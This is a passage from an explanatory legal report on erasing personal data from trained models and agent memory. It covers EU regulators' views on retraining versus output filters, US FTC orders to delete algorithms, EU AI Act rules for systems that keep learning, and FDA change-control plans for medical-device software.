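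If a company trained a model on personal data unlawfully, a regulator can fine it or order it to erase part of the training data. If partial erasure isn't possible, the regulator can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. The factors the EDPB lists for regulators to weigh include the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, the volume of data, and technical and financial feasibility. A regulator may also consider that the company could retrain the model instead. A company that builds on another company's model should have checked whether the developer obtained its data lawfully. If the developer made the model anonymous before release, an earlier breach should not affect its later use.

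### The same fact in a record and in weights

CNIL accepts that people can exercise their rights over a searchable knowledge base, such as the shop's case database, without special technical difficulty. The German regulators' joint guidance on such systems, DSK (2025), likewise holds that the organisations running them must ensure the right to erasure. Weights require a different procedure:

| | Record in the case database | Same fact in the weights |
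|---|---|---|
| Finding it | Search for Mara's name, then trace the copies | Ask the model questions; Mara may have to supply prompts that reveal her data |
| Removing it | Delete the record and everything made from it that identifies her | Retrain without her data; if that is disproportionate, filter the outputs |
| Checking | Search again and inspect the files | Query and attack the model again, which can't rule out every other method |
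| Reasons to refuse | The exceptions in the GDPR | The same exceptions; the difficulty and cost of retraining also carry weight |

The company normally has one month to respond and can extend this by two months for complex or numerous requests. It can collect several requests and retrain once, with a filter in place until then. It should also give its customers the updated model, because an old copy on a customer's server still contains the data.

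CNIL gives two examples of how to weigh the cost. A developer may in principle refuse a public figure who asks to be removed from a large language model that properly informs people about public roles. If an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim, the company must in principle offer a solution. A company that can refuse a request today may have to grant it once unlearning methods improve. The shop would have a weak case for refusing Mara, because retraining a small adapter without her chats costs far less than retraining the model underneath.

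An answer about Mara may also come from a search rather than from the model's weights. If another firm supplied the knowledge base being searched, Mara would have to turn to that firm. The tests described earlier for locating a change are therefore legally useful too.

### Can an output filter satisfy an erasure request?

An output filter blocks or changes forbidden parts of an answer but leaves the data in the weights, so it is a form of suppression.

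The German digital industry association BVDW (2025) argues that personal data cannot later be erased from a language model because the model contains no editable records of people, and that controlling particular outputs is the effective protection. It also says there is no real-world proof of a relevant extraction risk for private details that appear only marginally in training data. The campaign group D64 (2025) takes a stricter view and wants providers to prove that the model itself resists attacks, so adding a filter to a weak model would not be enough.

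CNIL takes a middle position. It prefers retraining, but where that is disproportionate it recommends filters, if the company shows that users can't get round them. It also recommends that the filters use general rules rather than a list of names. For example, the shop could block all customers' home cities from its agent's replies. If it blocked only Mara's, a refusal could reveal that she had been in the training data and had asked to be removed.

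The EDPB lists both output filters and unlearning among measures that can reduce the harm to people, but it does not decide whether a filter counts as erasure under Article 17. It also notes that controls on outputs may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model.

BVDW is right that nobody can open the weights and delete a line about Mara, but a company can retrain the model, so removal is often possible but expensive. BVDW's point about marginal data is also less reassuring when a shop has fine-tuned a model on a small set of its own chats. A filter, like other kinds of suppression, is easier to defend for a closed model than for one with public weights.

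### US orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used a broader remedy against companies that obtained data wrongly. One was Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to FTC (2021), the company turned on face recognition without asking most of its users. It also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them.

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete those photos and videos. Within 90 days it also had to delete "face embeddings", lists of numbers computed from faces, unless the users had consented. It had the same 90 days to delete all models and algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a sworn statement.

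The rule in the Everalbum order depends on where a model came from, not on whether anyone could extract personal data from it, which is the EDPB's test. Everalbum had to delete its models even if they revealed nothing about any user, so a filter would not have been a defence. The order does not define "algorithm", so it is unclear whether a written skill that an agent derived from the data would count. It also does not mention a new model distilled from the old one.

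The remedy had a precedent in the FTC's 2019 order against the political data firm Cambridge Analytica. That order also covered algorithms and equations, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*. But settlements with Google and Facebook had let those companies keep technology built on wrongly obtained data. FTC Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the Everalbum terms an "important course correction", JOLT Digest reports.

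In March 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case about a weight-loss app that had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission. They agreed to delete the data, destroy any models or algorithms built with that data and pay $1.5 million. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a similar deletion requirement in December 2023, in a case about face recognition in its shops.

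The Everalbum order runs for at least 20 years, so its remedy remains in force. It is harder to predict whether the FTC would demand that remedy in a new case, because the agency's leadership has changed since the Rite Aid settlement. Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid all agreed to their terms, so these cases do not show how much a court would order if a company contested the case.

### The EU AI Act and systems that keep learning

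Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, as quoted by the EDPB, defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means the definition also covers a system with a frozen model. The Act treats a model as only one component of a system, so a memory store or skill file outside the model can still be part of the system.

The main duties apply to high-risk systems. The shop's refund agent would probably not be one, but a tool that ranks the shop's job applicants would. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. If the tool ranked men higher, the shop hired mostly men, and the tool then trained on those hires as examples of good applicants, each round would strengthen the bias.

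The same loop can form with frozen weights if the tool saves notes on successful hires and reads them before it ranks the next applicants. The Act does not define "continue to learn", so it is unclear whether the rule on feedback loops covers this tool. If learning meant only weight updates, the rule would not cover the tool, even though it has the problem the rule addresses. Counting lasting memory as learning fits the rule's purpose better.

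After a "substantial modification", a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment under Article 43 to check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the developer did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the developer set in advance and documented don't count.

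The definition refers to a change to the system, so a new skill file can qualify as well as new weights. A developer can plan a monthly retraining run by describing its data and the scores that the new version must reach, but can't list in advance every lesson that an agent might write for itself. The developer could set limits on the subjects of new skills and the tests they must pass, but the Act doesn't settle whether such limits are specific enough. Removal can raise the same issue, because unlearning one person's data may lower a model's accuracy for others.

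These duties don't apply yet. The definitions have applied since February 2025, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

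Privacy law already applies when AI systems learn from personal data. When a company relies on "legitimate interest" to use people's data, the European Data Protection Board asks regulators to consider whether users knew that a model would adapt to what they typed. It may also matter whether a user's data changed the service only for that user or for everyone. A personal memory store may therefore be easier to justify than training shared weights on the same chats.

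### Planned changes to medical devices

Normally, a company needs new clearance or approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a medical device. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without another submission.

The FDA's final guidance, issued in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, a company might sell software that flags possible strokes on adults' brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, with a protocol that requires each version to detect at least 92% of strokes in a fixed test set without raising more false alarms. The company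 could then release a version to hospitals if it detected 94% with no more false alarms, but not if it detected only 90%. Using the software on children would fall outside the plan and require a new submission.

Plans can cover updates made automatically or by people, and changes for one hospital or for all. The law refers to changes to a device, which could include a new instruction or memory record that alters the software's results. But the guidance focuses on AI models, and the protocol it describes covers data, retraining, testing and updates. The guidance does not specify how precisely a company would have to describe skills that an agent has not yet written. A hospital agent that saved a new rule after every difficult case would be hard to fit into such a plan, even if its weights never changed.
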